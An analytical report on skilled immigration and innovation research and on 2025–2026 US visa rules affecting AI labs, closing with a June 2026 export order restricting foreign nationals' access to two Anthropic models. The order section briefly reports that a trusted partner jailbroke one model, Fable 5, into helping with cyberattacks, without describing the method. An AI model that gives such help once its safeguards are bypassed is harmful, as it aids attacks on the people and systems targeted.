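In 1921 and 1924, Congress passed laws to reduce immigration from southern and eastern Europe. The 1924 law capped each country's yearly arrivals at 2 percent of the number of its people living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had come. It exempted professors and students.

Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, studied the biographies of 82,094 American scientists. Before 1924, scientists from southern and eastern Europe arrived at about the same rate as those from the north and west. Afterwards their numbers fell, while arrivals from the north and west kept growing. By the mid-1950s the United States had missed out on an estimated 1,164 scientists, or about 38 a year, more than half of whom would have come as students. In an earlier version, *Immigration, Science and Invention*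 (2019), Moser and San estimated the total at 1,170.

This bears on whether a government can welcome the scientists it wants while treating their compatriots harshly. In the 1920s that seems to have worked for scientists already in the United States, since 95 percent of those from southern and eastern Europe stayed, but it failed to attract new ones. Resentment may not be the whole reason. The law admitted students only to study and gave no exemption to scientists in industry, so a young Pole who hoped to work for an American company had practical reasons to go elsewhere. Some Jewish scientists went to Palestine, where many joined the Technion, now Israel's leading university of technology.

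In the fields where these scientists had been strong, patenting by American scientists fell by 30 percent compared with other fields of physical science. Patenting in the same fields didn't fall in Canada, which had no such quotas, so the American decline probably wasn't just due to a lack of new ideas in those fields.

Moser and colleagues estimate that the missing scientists would have produced only about 6 percent of the missing patents themselves. US-born scientists would have produced most of the rest with the missing scientists' help. About 18 percent fewer scientists worked in the affected fields, and each produced about half as many patents. The career of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for writing papers with hundreds of people, suggests how this can happen. The United States refused to let him back in between 1954 and 1963. Of his 100 main collaborators, 60 percent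 of those he began working with before that period were American, compared with 24 percent of those he began working with during it.

The indirect effect still looks too big. The estimate implies that the absence of 568 physical scientists reduced American patents by 21,674, or 38 per scientist, although each would have produced only two or three. Some of the research may have just moved between fields. If an American chemist left an affected field for an unaffected one, patents would fall in the first and rise in the second, and this method would count the change as a loss even if the national total stayed the same. It is also odd that US-born scientists became so much less productive under the quotas, since those already in the émigré chemists' fields had become no more productive. The Canadian comparison makes it likely that the quotas harmed American science, but the harm may have been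 much smaller than 21,674 patents.

### Mathematicians competing for posts

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. They were excellent and had worked for decades with little contact with the West, so they were much stronger in some branches of mathematics than in others. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (George Borjas and Kirk Doran, 2012) compared Americans who worked in the Soviet specialities with those who didn't.

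American mathematicians in the fields where Soviets specialized published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived. Some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, and there was little sign that the total output of American mathematics had grown.

Moser and colleagues suggest that the two groups were competing for journal space and other resources that couldn't expand quickly. If a department with one post in algebra hires a Russian instead of an American, the country gains only the difference between their work, and it would lose no more than that by refusing the Russian a visa. Counting papers probably understates the difference, because a journal with a fixed number of pages prints about the same number of papers however good the authors are.

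### The H-1B lottery, and jobs that moved abroad

The H-1B lottery awards visas at random, which makes it similar to a clinical trial. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared companies that won visas in the lottery with companies that applied and lost. The winners were no more innovative than the losers, according to the summary of the study in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2023).

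The lottery is good evidence about what one more visa does for one company, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the United States had no H-1B workers. A company that loses can often hire an American, or a foreign graduate who already has permission to work, but this would be harder if every other company were trying to do the same. Comparing winners with losers also misses any benefit that spreads beyond the winning company, since the losers would get it too. And most H-1B workers aren't researchers, so an extra one would probably not lead to many patents.

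Another study of the same visa, *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2026), found economic gains without more patents. It used the temporary increase in the visa cap between 1999 and 2003. Industries that relied more on H-1B workers saw bigger rises in income for US-born workers and earlier immigrants, mostly in jobs outside science and technology. The industries that bought their products gained too, which suggests the visa workers made companies more productive. Patenting didn't rise as a direct result, so Abramitzky and colleagues think the workers helped companies do existing tasks better.

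Studies that count patents miss much of the valuable work in AI. An engineer who makes a training run 10 percent cheaper has helped the lab a great deal, but the lab will probably keep the method secret rather than patent it.

Companies can also hire the same people in another country. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon (2024) studied multinational companies after the H-1B cap fell sharply in 2004. Those with the largest visa shortages hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China.

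A lab with an office in Toronto could therefore keep a researcher who was refused an American visa. Meera could work there for the same company on the same models. The United States would lose her taxes, any company she later founded, and whatever her colleagues in California would have learned from her in person. The value of that learning is unclear, since Waldinger found no effect from losing people in the same department.

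### Who gets credit for a third of innovation

Immigrants were responsible for 32 percent of American innovation between 1990 and 2016, according to the best-known estimate of their overall contribution, which comes from a later version of the study by Bernstein and colleagues. They had no list of immigrant inventors, so they inferred who was an immigrant from Social Security numbers. Until 2011, the first five digits showed roughly when the government had issued a number. People born in the United States normally get one in childhood, so someone who got theirs in their twenties or later was probably an immigrant.

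By this test, immigrants made up 16 percent of inventors and produced 23 percent of patents. Their patents were at least as good as other inventors' by the usual measures, including how often later inventors cited them and how the stock market reacted to them. Immigrants who came as children count as US-born, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

To find out how much inventors help each other, Bernstein and colleagues identified 9,405 inventors who died at 60 or younger and matched each with a similar inventor who hadn't died. The co-authors of immigrants who died went on to produce about 16 percent less than they otherwise would have, according to Kermani and McQuade (2025), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*. Co-authors of US-born inventors who died produced about 9 percent less. Differences in age, past success and similar factors couldn't explain the gap.

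Bernstein and colleagues use a simple model to convert these effects into shares of all American innovation. They calculate that US-born inventors would have produced 60 percent of it without immigrants, and immigrants would have produced 15 percent without the US-born. The remaining 25 percent exists only because the two groups worked together, and there is no obviously right way to divide it between them.

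| What counts as the immigrants' contribution | Share of innovation |
|---|---|
| What they would have produced without US-born colleagues | 15% |
| The patents they actually produced | 23% |
| What they would have produced alone, plus the help they gave US-born colleagues | 32% |
| Everything the US-born would not have produced alone | 40% |

The 32 percent figure combines the 15 percent that immigrants would have produced alone with another 17 percent that US-born inventors produced thanks to immigrants. More than half of this widely cited third is therefore work by US-born people. The 40 percent in the last row comes from the same model. Of the four figures, it is the closest to what the country would lose if every immigrant inventor vanished and nobody took their places.

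In reality, some people would. Bernstein and colleagues write that they can't estimate how a change in the number of immigrant inventors would affect everyone else, because the study leaves out effects such as competition for jobs. Losing a partner halfway through a project is also worse than never having had one, so estimates based on the deaths may overstate how much inventors rely on immigrants in the long run. The result also depends a good deal on the details of the model. The same approach gave 36 percent in the 2023 version.

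Estimates that account for how people adjust to immigration can be much smaller. In *Immigration, Innovation, and Growth*, Terry, Chaney and colleagues (2026) find that immigration raises local innovation and wages within five years. Their model suggests that the growth in immigration since 1965 may have raised both by 5 percent nationwide. This estimate covers all immigrants, few of whom are inventors, and includes people's responses to immigration as well as what immigrants do themselves. It doesn't contradict the 32 percent figure, which divides credit for past inventions, but that figure may be a poor guide to what would happen with fewer immigrants.

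In *Brain Freeze*, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026) estimate the effects of a one-third cut in the number of foreign science and technology graduates entering the American workforce each year, which they expect from restrictions the Trump administration has proposed. The skilled science and technology workforce would shrink by 6.2 percent, and the number of workers in it with doctorates would fall by 11.4 percent. After a decade the economy would be $240 billion to $481 billion a year smaller. Any such forecast depends on a guess about how many of the missing workers would be replaced. Clemens and his colleagues, two of whom work for the pro-immigration Institute for Progress, argue that neither Americans nor workers abroad are likely to fill the gap. However, the studies of mathematicians, the lottery and foreign offices all suggest that there would be some replacement.

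### How companies find foreign PhDs

Whether a company can replace a foreign researcher depends partly on how it found them. Fry and Glennon traced how companies found the AI graduates they followed, most of whom had earned their first degrees abroad. Companies struggle to judge a degree from a university they don't know, and foreign students have few American contacts. Professors and internships help with both problems.

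A professor who studied in China or India can judge how good a student from there is, and may have met the student already. In a survey, 60 percent of immigrant students said they had known their adviser before starting the doctorate, compared with 45 percent of US-born students. After adjusting for university, department and earlier publications, students from low- and middle-income Asian countries, nearly all of them Chinese or Indian, were about 13 percentage points more likely than US-born students to have an adviser from one of those countries.

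Some advisers then help their students get into companies. Of the Asian students, 27 percent said their adviser had directly arranged an internship, compared with 5 percent of US-born students. Few people answered the survey, so these figures are rough, but the career records also show Asian students taking many more internships. An internship lets a company watch someone work before deciding whether to hire them. About half of the Asian graduates took their first job at a leading technology company, compared with a quarter of the US-born graduates.

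Fry and Glennon conclude that the system is fragile. A rule that kept out foreign professors could reduce the number of foreign researchers reaching AI companies years later, even if student visas stayed easy to get. This seems right, but we can't tell from their data how much research would be lost, because a company that lost its intern from Tsinghua might hire an equally good one from Ohio State. The graduates also finished between 2014 and 2018, and the leading employers include Disney and the bank Wells Fargo, so the study is only weak evidence of how frontier labs hire today.

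### Why the results differ, and which ones fit the labs

The studies disagree largely because they look at different groups of people. The émigré chemists had been professors in what was then the world's leading country for chemistry, while a typical H-1B worker is a competent professional whom an employer can often replace. The gains from skilled immigration probably come disproportionately from a small number of people, so a study of average visa holders will mostly miss those gains.

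A government can't easily admit only those few, because many arrive before anyone knows how good they are. In a review O'Brien cites, 47 percent of recent American winners of major scientific prizes were born abroad, and two-thirds of those had first come as students. A policy that required proof of exceptional ability would have turned many of them away.

The effect on American scientists also depends on whether a field can add jobs. American chemistry could take in refugees and attract new Americans at the same time because companies could open more laboratories. University mathematics in the 1990s had a fairly fixed number of posts, so the Soviet mathematicians took some that Americans would have had.

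Frontier labs are mostly like chemistry in this respect. They have grown enormously and compete so hard for the best people that a brilliant foreign researcher is unlikely to leave a brilliant American without a job. The exception is computing power, because a lab has only so much of it in a given month, and each researcher's experiments leave less for everyone else's. If computing power is scarce enough, adding researchers will do little for a lab's progress, and losing some will do less harm than their talent would suggest.

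The labs also resemble the settings where colleagues helped each other most. The clearest effects in these studies are on people who worked together directly, and large teams build frontier models. Secrecy probably makes such contact more valuable, because a researcher can't learn a rival lab's methods from its papers. It also means the United States loses more when a researcher leaves for a foreign competitor than when a mathematician moves to Paris and keeps publishing.

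The evidence on émigré chemists is probably the best guide for the few dozen people who lead research at each lab, and it suggests that the loss would be larger than the number of departures implies. The H-1B studies are a better guide for the many engineers who work with them, because a lab could replace more of these engineers at home or employ them abroad.

Each of these events removed a far smaller share of researchers than American AI draws from abroad. Germany dismissed 17 percent of its academic chemists and still had to settle for weaker replacements. The quotas kept about 1,200 scientists out of the United States, which had more than 80,000 at the time. Losing 65 percent of a field's leading people would leave far more posts to fill and far fewer experienced people to train the newcomers. The damage would probably grow faster than the number of people lost, but no natural experiment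 has tested that.

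## American immigration rules and the dispute over them, 2025–2026

Since January 2025, the American government has tried to make almost every step from student visa to citizenship slower, more expensive or less certain. If a country that needs foreign researchers has to stay attractive to them, the government should have been making visas easier to get. Many of the changes have not taken effect. By December 2026, courts had stopped two of the largest, and two more were only proposals.

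### Students

The oldest of the current restrictions, a proclamation Trump issued in May 2020, bars Chinese citizens from coming for graduate study or research if they have ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian science for military purposes. It exempts undergraduates. The government has never published a list of the institutions, so some applicants can't know whether their former university counts until a consular officer refuses them. The proclamation has no end date, and Joe Biden kept it in force throughout his term.

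The State Department stopped interviewing student visa applicants for about three weeks in May and June 2025 while it prepared to screen their social media accounts. Applicants now have to make those accounts public, according to *Policy Actions Aimed at International Students and Scholars* (2026), a summary by the AAU, an association of leading research universities that has sued over some of the new rules. The government also cancelled the records of more than 4,700 students that spring, then restored thousands after judges intervened. A travel ban now covers 39 countries, including Iran but not China or India.

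The biggest change for doctoral students would be the end of "duration of status", which lets them stay until they finish their degree. On July 17, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule that gives each student a fixed end date at most four years away. Anyone who needs longer has to apply for an extension. The median doctoral student takes nearly six years, so most foreign doctoral students would need at least one extension.

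An extension costs more than $400, and a fast decision costs over $2,000 extra, according to Brookings' *What does the new duration of status rule mean for international students*. The government already takes at least six months to process such applications, and DHS expects the rule to add more than 400,000 applications a year. Students could continue studying for 240 days while waiting, but might then have to stop. They would also need permission to change universities, as doctoral students sometimes do when their adviser takes a job elsewhere.

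The government also went back to fixed terms in 1981, after the hostage crisis in Iran, and gave them up two years later. The new rule was due to take effect on September 15, 2026. A federal court in Massachusetts postponed it nationwide the day before, according to MIT's *Major Immigration Updates* (2026), so the old system remains in place during the case.

A less prominent change, already in force, restricts internships for foreign students. They often do these under Curricular Practical Training, which lets them work as part of their course. On August 24, 2026, DHS told universities to approve this only when the degree requires such work from every student. Harvard, MIT and others paused some approvals, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), and university associations sued in October. Few computer science doctorates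 require an internship, but internships are one of the main ways AI companies get to know foreign students.

### Graduates

On October 8, 2026, DHS proposed charging $70,000 the first time a student uses Optional Practical Training (OPT) and $30,000 each time after that. The fees for a science graduate who works for the full three years would total $100,000, or $130,000 if the student had also used OPT for an internship before graduating. Students are more likely to do that now that the other kind of internship permission is harder to get.

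The university, not the student or the employer, would have to pay the proposed fee. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) lists the proposal's aims as combating fraud, strengthening the immigration system and protecting American workers. DHS also expects the fee to make universities recommend only their most promising students.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, thinks DHS's own analysis undermines the claim that the fee would make universities more selective about science and technology students. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, points out that every scenario DHS modelled leaves the number of those students on OPT unchanged. If that were right, the fee couldn't have that effect. Shen cites an outside estimate that total participation in OPT would fall by 23 to 99 percent, depending on who paid the fee.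 Universities make only about $13,700 a year on a typical foreign master's student, so many could not absorb the fee. They usually make nothing on doctoral students, whom they pay to study.

Comments on the proposal closed on November 9, and DHS has not finalised it. The department can change OPT this way because regulations created the programme and no statute requires it, as DHS noted in a January 2026 letter described in EIG Law's *DHS Confirms Review of OPT and STEM OPT* (2026).

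### Workers

In September 2025, Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. A month later, guidance exempted people already in the country who were switching from a student visa. The fee therefore never applied to most of the foreign graduates whom AI labs hire from American universities, though it did apply to researchers whom labs wanted to bring directly from abroad.

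Judges disagree about whether the president's power to restrict entry to the country lets him charge a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In December 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. upheld the fee because Congress has given the president broad power to restrict who enters. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He considered the fee a tax, which only Congress can authorise. The government replied that it isn't a tax, and that the president could impose it even if it were (Bloomberg Government, *DHS Says Trump H-1B Fee Isn’t a Tax, Should Continue on Appeal*, 2026).

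In July, an appeals court in Boston refused to restore the fee while it considers the case (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). On September 18, Trump extended the fee anyway, to September 21, 2027. IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026) then reported that a judge in California had also ruled against the fee, finding that agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure. The government was still unable to collect the fee in late October. The Washington ruling is also under appeal, and if the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to decide.

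DHS has meanwhile proposed a second fee, of $103,265, on different legal grounds. Immigration law lets the department recover the cost of processing applications. In *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), DHS calculated the fee by dividing $8.78 billion of costs at six agencies, including the immigration courts, by the 85,000 H-1B places available each year. Most of these costs have little to do with H-1B workers. DHS considered spreading them over all applicants but rejected the idea because it judged that many of the others had less money.

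This fee would apply whether the worker was in the United States or abroad, and employers might have to pay it on top of the $100,000. Universities and non-profit research bodies would be exempt. An immigration lawyer quoted by McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*, said the proposal includes no refund if the government refuses the petition. Comments closed in September. If DHS finalizes the rule, it will apply to petitions filed in 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

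The H-1B lottery now gives each applicant between one and four entries, depending on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. This change favours seniority more than AI expertise. In *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, Kraus (2025) gives the example of an experienced event planner who could have better odds than a better-paid young AI engineer. The Institute for Progress estimated that the change would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3 percent.

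Frontier labs should still benefit, because they pay even junior researchers far more than most employers do. In the random draw for fiscal year 2026, about 35 percent of applicants won. If applicants had averaged two entries each, someone with four would have won almost 60 percent of the time.

DHS is also considering abolishing the 60 days that H-1B workers get to find a new employer after losing a job. A September 2026 order directs agencies to consider recent layoffs when they review H-1B petitions, which could cause trouble for large technology companies that cut some teams while hiring for AI.

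### Green cards

Congress sets the limit on green cards for people from any one country, and none of these measures changes it. Even in the first preference category, which covers outstanding researchers, applicants now reaching the front of the queue have waited about three years if born in China and almost four if born in India.

Trump's Gold Card offers a quicker decision to anyone who pays $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. Kraus points out that Chinese and Indian applicants might still have to wait years after paying, because the country limits apply to them too.

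### What it takes to hire one Chinese graduate

Wei is a hypothetical researcher who was born in Nanjing and came to the United States at 22. He spends six years on a doctorate in computer science, and a frontier lab in San Francisco offers him $400,000 a year. His first university has no military ties, so the 2020 proclamation doesn't affect him. The table compares his path under three sets of rules, as if each had applied throughout.

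| Step | Rules in 2024 | Rules in December 2026 | If every blocked or proposed rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year doctorate | No extension needed | No extension needed | At least one extension, for over $400 |
| Internship at the lab | His university can approve it as part of his course | He probably has to use some of his OPT | The same, and his university pays $70,000 |
| Three years of OPT after graduating | A few hundred dollars | A few hundred dollars | His university pays $100,000, or $60,000 more if he did the internship on OPT |
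| Chance of winning an H-1B place in three yearly draws | About 73% | About 93% | Probably higher, if the fee deters other employers |
| New H-1B fee | None | None | The lab pays $103,265 |

These chances are rough estimates based on the odds for fiscal year 2026. They leave out the second draw for people with American graduate degrees, which would improve his chances. Even so, Wei seems to be better off in the H-1B lottery now than he was in 2024, although the rules for interns are stricter.

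Under the proposed rules, the lab could easily afford its part of the cost. It might even welcome the $103,265 fee if it drove other employers out of the lottery. OPT is the bigger risk, because his university would have to pay $100,000 for a student who is about to leave. The lab might offer to cover it, but Shen notes that DHS has not explained how universities could recover the money from employers. The extra extension of stay that the July rule requires for OPT could also delay his start, according to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026).

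If his university refused, the lab could employ him in Toronto and enter him in the lottery from there. It would then have to pay the $103,265, plus the $100,000 fee for workers abroad if the courts restored it. With that fee, the total would be $203,265, the same as for three years of OPT after graduation followed by an H-1B.

The lab could avoid both H-1B fees by getting him an O-1, the visa for people of extraordinary ability. He might qualify if he has published important work, but a student who has yet to do his best work probably wouldn't. Even with an O-1, he would wait about three years for a green card at the current pace. A visa also wouldn't guarantee access to everything at the lab, since a June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

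### The case for tighter rules

Supporters of the restrictions argue that foreign graduates compete with Americans on unfair terms. Ma and Hollingsworth (2026), in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work*, quote DHS calling OPT a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor". Part of the advantage is that foreign students and their employers generally don't pay Social Security and Medicare taxes, which saves an employer about $6,100 a year on a salary of $80,000. The exemption normally ends after five calendar years in the country, so it seldom helps companies that hire people with American doctorates. The Soviet mathematicians who took posts from Americans in the 1990s are better evidence that foreign researchers can harm the careers of people already in a field.

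The second argument is that people abuse the system. In some "pay-to-stay" schemes, school officials took money to falsely report that students were attending classes. The Center for Immigration Studies (2025), a think tank that favours less immigration, notes that at least 2,100 people who arrived on student visas between 2000 and 2010 still held student status 15 to 25 years later. In May 2026, immigration officials said they had identified 10,000 students with suspect OPT employers. That is equal to about 2 percent of the number of people with OPT permission in 2024, and working for a suspect employer doesn't prove that a student did anything wrong. But it is a lot of students for universities to have missed, and regular checks by immigration officers might catch some of them.

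The security argument applies most directly to frontier labs, because a researcher who stole a lab's methods could save a foreign rival years of work. The Center for Immigration Studies argues that fixed terms would give officers a regular chance to check what a student is doing. Kraus replies that labs could vet staff and protect their computers better, and that China is already too close behind to gain much by copying. The second reply is weaker than the first, since even a small lead may matter a great deal. The fees do little for security, because a spy would pay the same as anyone else and a foreign government could afford it.

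The H-1B programme has far more applicants than places, and the best argument for high fees is that they give the places to the employers who want them most. Someone can accept this argument and still think that some foreign researchers are extremely valuable. If a lab won't pay $103,265 for a researcher it expects to employ for six years, it probably doesn't need that person very much. The argument is much weaker for OPT, because the university is charged the fee while the lab benefits.

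### The case against them

The main objection is that the United States would lose researchers before anyone knew how good they were. O'Brien, of the Institute for Progress, argues that the proposed fee would essentially destroy OPT. More college-educated professionals join the American workforce through OPT than through any other work visa programme, including the H-1B. Three-quarters of the international students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023, so the government would be interfering with a system that keeps most of these graduates.

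Border Patrol encounters at the Mexican border fell by more than 80 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. In the Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* (2026), the economist Paola Sapienza welcomes this fall, which she thinks has made the country more secure. She is concerned about the less noticed rules for recruiting scientists and engineers. A government could follow her advice on those rules without loosening control of the border.

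Technology companies make a similar argument, though they also have an interest in cheaper hiring. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the government in September 2026 to withdraw the $103,265 fee. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to the Biden administration in 2023, describing a shortage of qualified American workers and criticising the limits of the H-1B system. This letter is perhaps better evidence of the company's need for foreign staff than its October warning to investors, because Anthropic wrote it before the restrictions of 2025 and 2026 and without a legal duty to list risks.

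Critics have also tried to estimate the damage from ending duration of status. A Brookings article co-written by Michael Clemens cites a study he also worked on, which puts the loss at $72 billion to $145 billion a year. DHS expects the change to cost a total of $3.3 billion over ten years. The higher estimate depends partly on a survey of about 1,000 foreign doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at American universities. Roughly half said they would definitely or probably not have come if they had known about the rule.

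Such answers probably overstate the effect. Survey respondents commit to nothing by saying they would have gone to Canada, and those who dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its effect. A student choosing between real offers might decide that Stanford was worth an extra application. But even if only a fifth of those who said they wouldn't have come actually stayed away, the country would lose about one in ten of its foreign doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, far more than the marginal effect DHS expects.

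### What has changed so far

New international enrolment at American universities fell by 17 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, and total international graduate enrolment fell by 12 percent, according to AAU. The figures come from a survey by the Institute of International Education, a non-profit that counts foreign students every year. By the institute's count, new enrolment had already fallen by 7 percent the previous year, when most new students had enrolled before Trump returned to office. If it had kept falling at that rate, only about ten of the 17 percentage points would be additional decline.

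The fees can't have caused even those ten points. Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B fee in September 2025, when most students had already started their courses, and the other fees came a year later. The more likely causes are the pause in visa interviews just before the summer rush, and the cancelled visas and general hostility of spring 2025. Some students may have postponed their courses rather than decided not to come. The survey also covers all subjects and levels of study, so it doesn't show how many future AI researchers stayed away.

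The H-1B fee had a clearer effect. Forum Together, which campaigns for immigration, cites government figures showing that employers filed 91 percent fewer petitions for workers abroad between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier. But they filled all 85,000 places for fiscal year 2027. Employers seem to have replaced people abroad with people already in the United States, who were exempt from the fee. This may have helped foreign graduates of American universities at the expense of researchers trained elsewhere. A fee without that exemption would probably reduce hiring more.

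Some scientists also seem to be leaving. McKenzie mentions a report by the American Institute of Physics, which found that a record number of foreign physicists with new American doctorates left the country in 2025, and suggested that they left because of worries about visas and research funding. Funding cuts affect American physicists too, so we can't tell how many of the foreigners would have stayed if the visa rules alone had been better. AI researchers have less reason to worry about government funding, since private companies are competing to hire them.

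### Trump's supporters, Congress and the midterms

Trump's supporters have disagreed about skilled immigration since before he took office. In December 2024 the activist Laura Loomer attacked the idea of making green cards easier to get. David Sacks, an investor Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, replied that the government should seal the border before discussing legal immigration. He also said nobody on the AI team would work on immigration policy. Kraus concludes that AI talent was not a priority when the administration made its immigration rules.

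In a 2024 Pew Research Center poll, 71 percent of Trump supporters and 87 percent of Kamala Harris supporters favoured admitting more highly skilled immigrants. But the question was general, so the results don't show how many voters would put admitting these immigrants ahead of protecting American graduates from competition.

Republicans in Congress are also divided. Senators Eric Schmitt and Jim Banks pressed DHS in November 2025 to restrict OPT, according to California Insider's *This Obscure Program Feeds the H-1B Visa* (2026). Banks has also introduced a bill to abolish OPT and give H-1B visas to the highest bidders. But Senator Lisa Murkowski and Representative Mike Lawler welcomed the June ruling against the $100,000 fee, as California Telegraph's *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000 H-1B fee* reported. Murkowski was worried about teachers in rural Alaska, and Lawler about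 hospitals. Lawler has introduced a bill with Democratic support to exempt health workers from the fee, but it would not help AI labs. A House bill introduced in May 2026 would help them by writing OPT into law, so that DHS could no longer abolish it by regulation.

The midterm elections of November 2026 have not changed any of these rules. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill that eases the rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. DHS can make both of its proposed fees final without a vote in Congress, although opponents would almost certainly sue.

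## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two of the company's new AI models. It withdrew the order 18 days later. Unlike visa rules, which determine who can work at an American lab, the order limited what people already at a lab could work with. Anthropic probably lost some research as a result, but outsiders can't tell how much because the company hasn't published how many staff were affected or what work they had to stop.

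### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two are technically similar, but Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using the models, including its own foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

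Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Formally, he imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In principle, Anthropic could have applied for a licence for a particular engineer, but it isn't publicly known whether it did.

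The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The government said that a trusted partner of Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown that Fable 5 could be made to help with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. A White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift them.

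Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the terms. According to DW, he withdrew all the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

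| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5, for Anthropic's foreign national staff | Fable 5, for Anthropic's foreign national staff | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 26 | Licence required | Licence required | Neither model available |
| June 26 to 30 | No licence required | Licence required | Mythos 5 for approved organisations only |
| From June 30 | No licence required | No licence required | Fable 5 back on July 1 |

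### The deemed-export rule

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore export technology to China by sharing it with a Chinese national in the same office.

The rule covers only controlled technology and source code, the version of a program that people write. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 weren't controlled until June 12. The Biden administration had put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that control in May 2025. Lutnick's letter created a new licence requirement for only these two models.

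Someone also has to release the technology. Suppose Wei, the researcher from Nanjing, works at Anthropic on an H-1B visa. If a colleague gives him a copy of a model's weights, that is probably a release, because with enough computing power he could run the model himself. If he types a question and reads the answer, he never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that having potential access to it isn't one.

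Distillation seems a weak reason to treat using a model as a deemed export, though the department could offer it as one. In distillation, a foreign lab copies much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

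US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the rule would have stopped applying to Meera at 35, when she got her green card, rather than at 40, when she became a citizen. For everyone else, a release counts as an export to the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. If Wei had become a Canadian citizen before he moved to California, a release to him would count as an export to Canada.

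Whether a company needs a licence normally depends on the foreign national's country, so a lab might need one for a Chinese engineer but not for a Canadian. Lutnick's order removed that distinction and treated a British citizen in San Francisco the same as a Chinese citizen in Beijing.

### Egan's analysis, and what the published letter added

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, concluded in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) that the government had used a familiar power in an unprecedented way. He thought the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often done this through "is-informed" letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking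 equipment to China. Those letters usually concern specific buyers and often come before public restrictions. The June order instead covered foreign nationals everywhere, and it applied to products that had needed no licence a few days earlier.

Egan also noted that the order broke sharply with the administration's hands-off policy on exports of AI models. He wrote that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that the department could end speculation about its motives by stating publicly what threat it saw and what steps would resolve it. He argued that without broader safety rules for AI, the government may be left with only private orders to one company at a time, which keep the industry and the public guessing.

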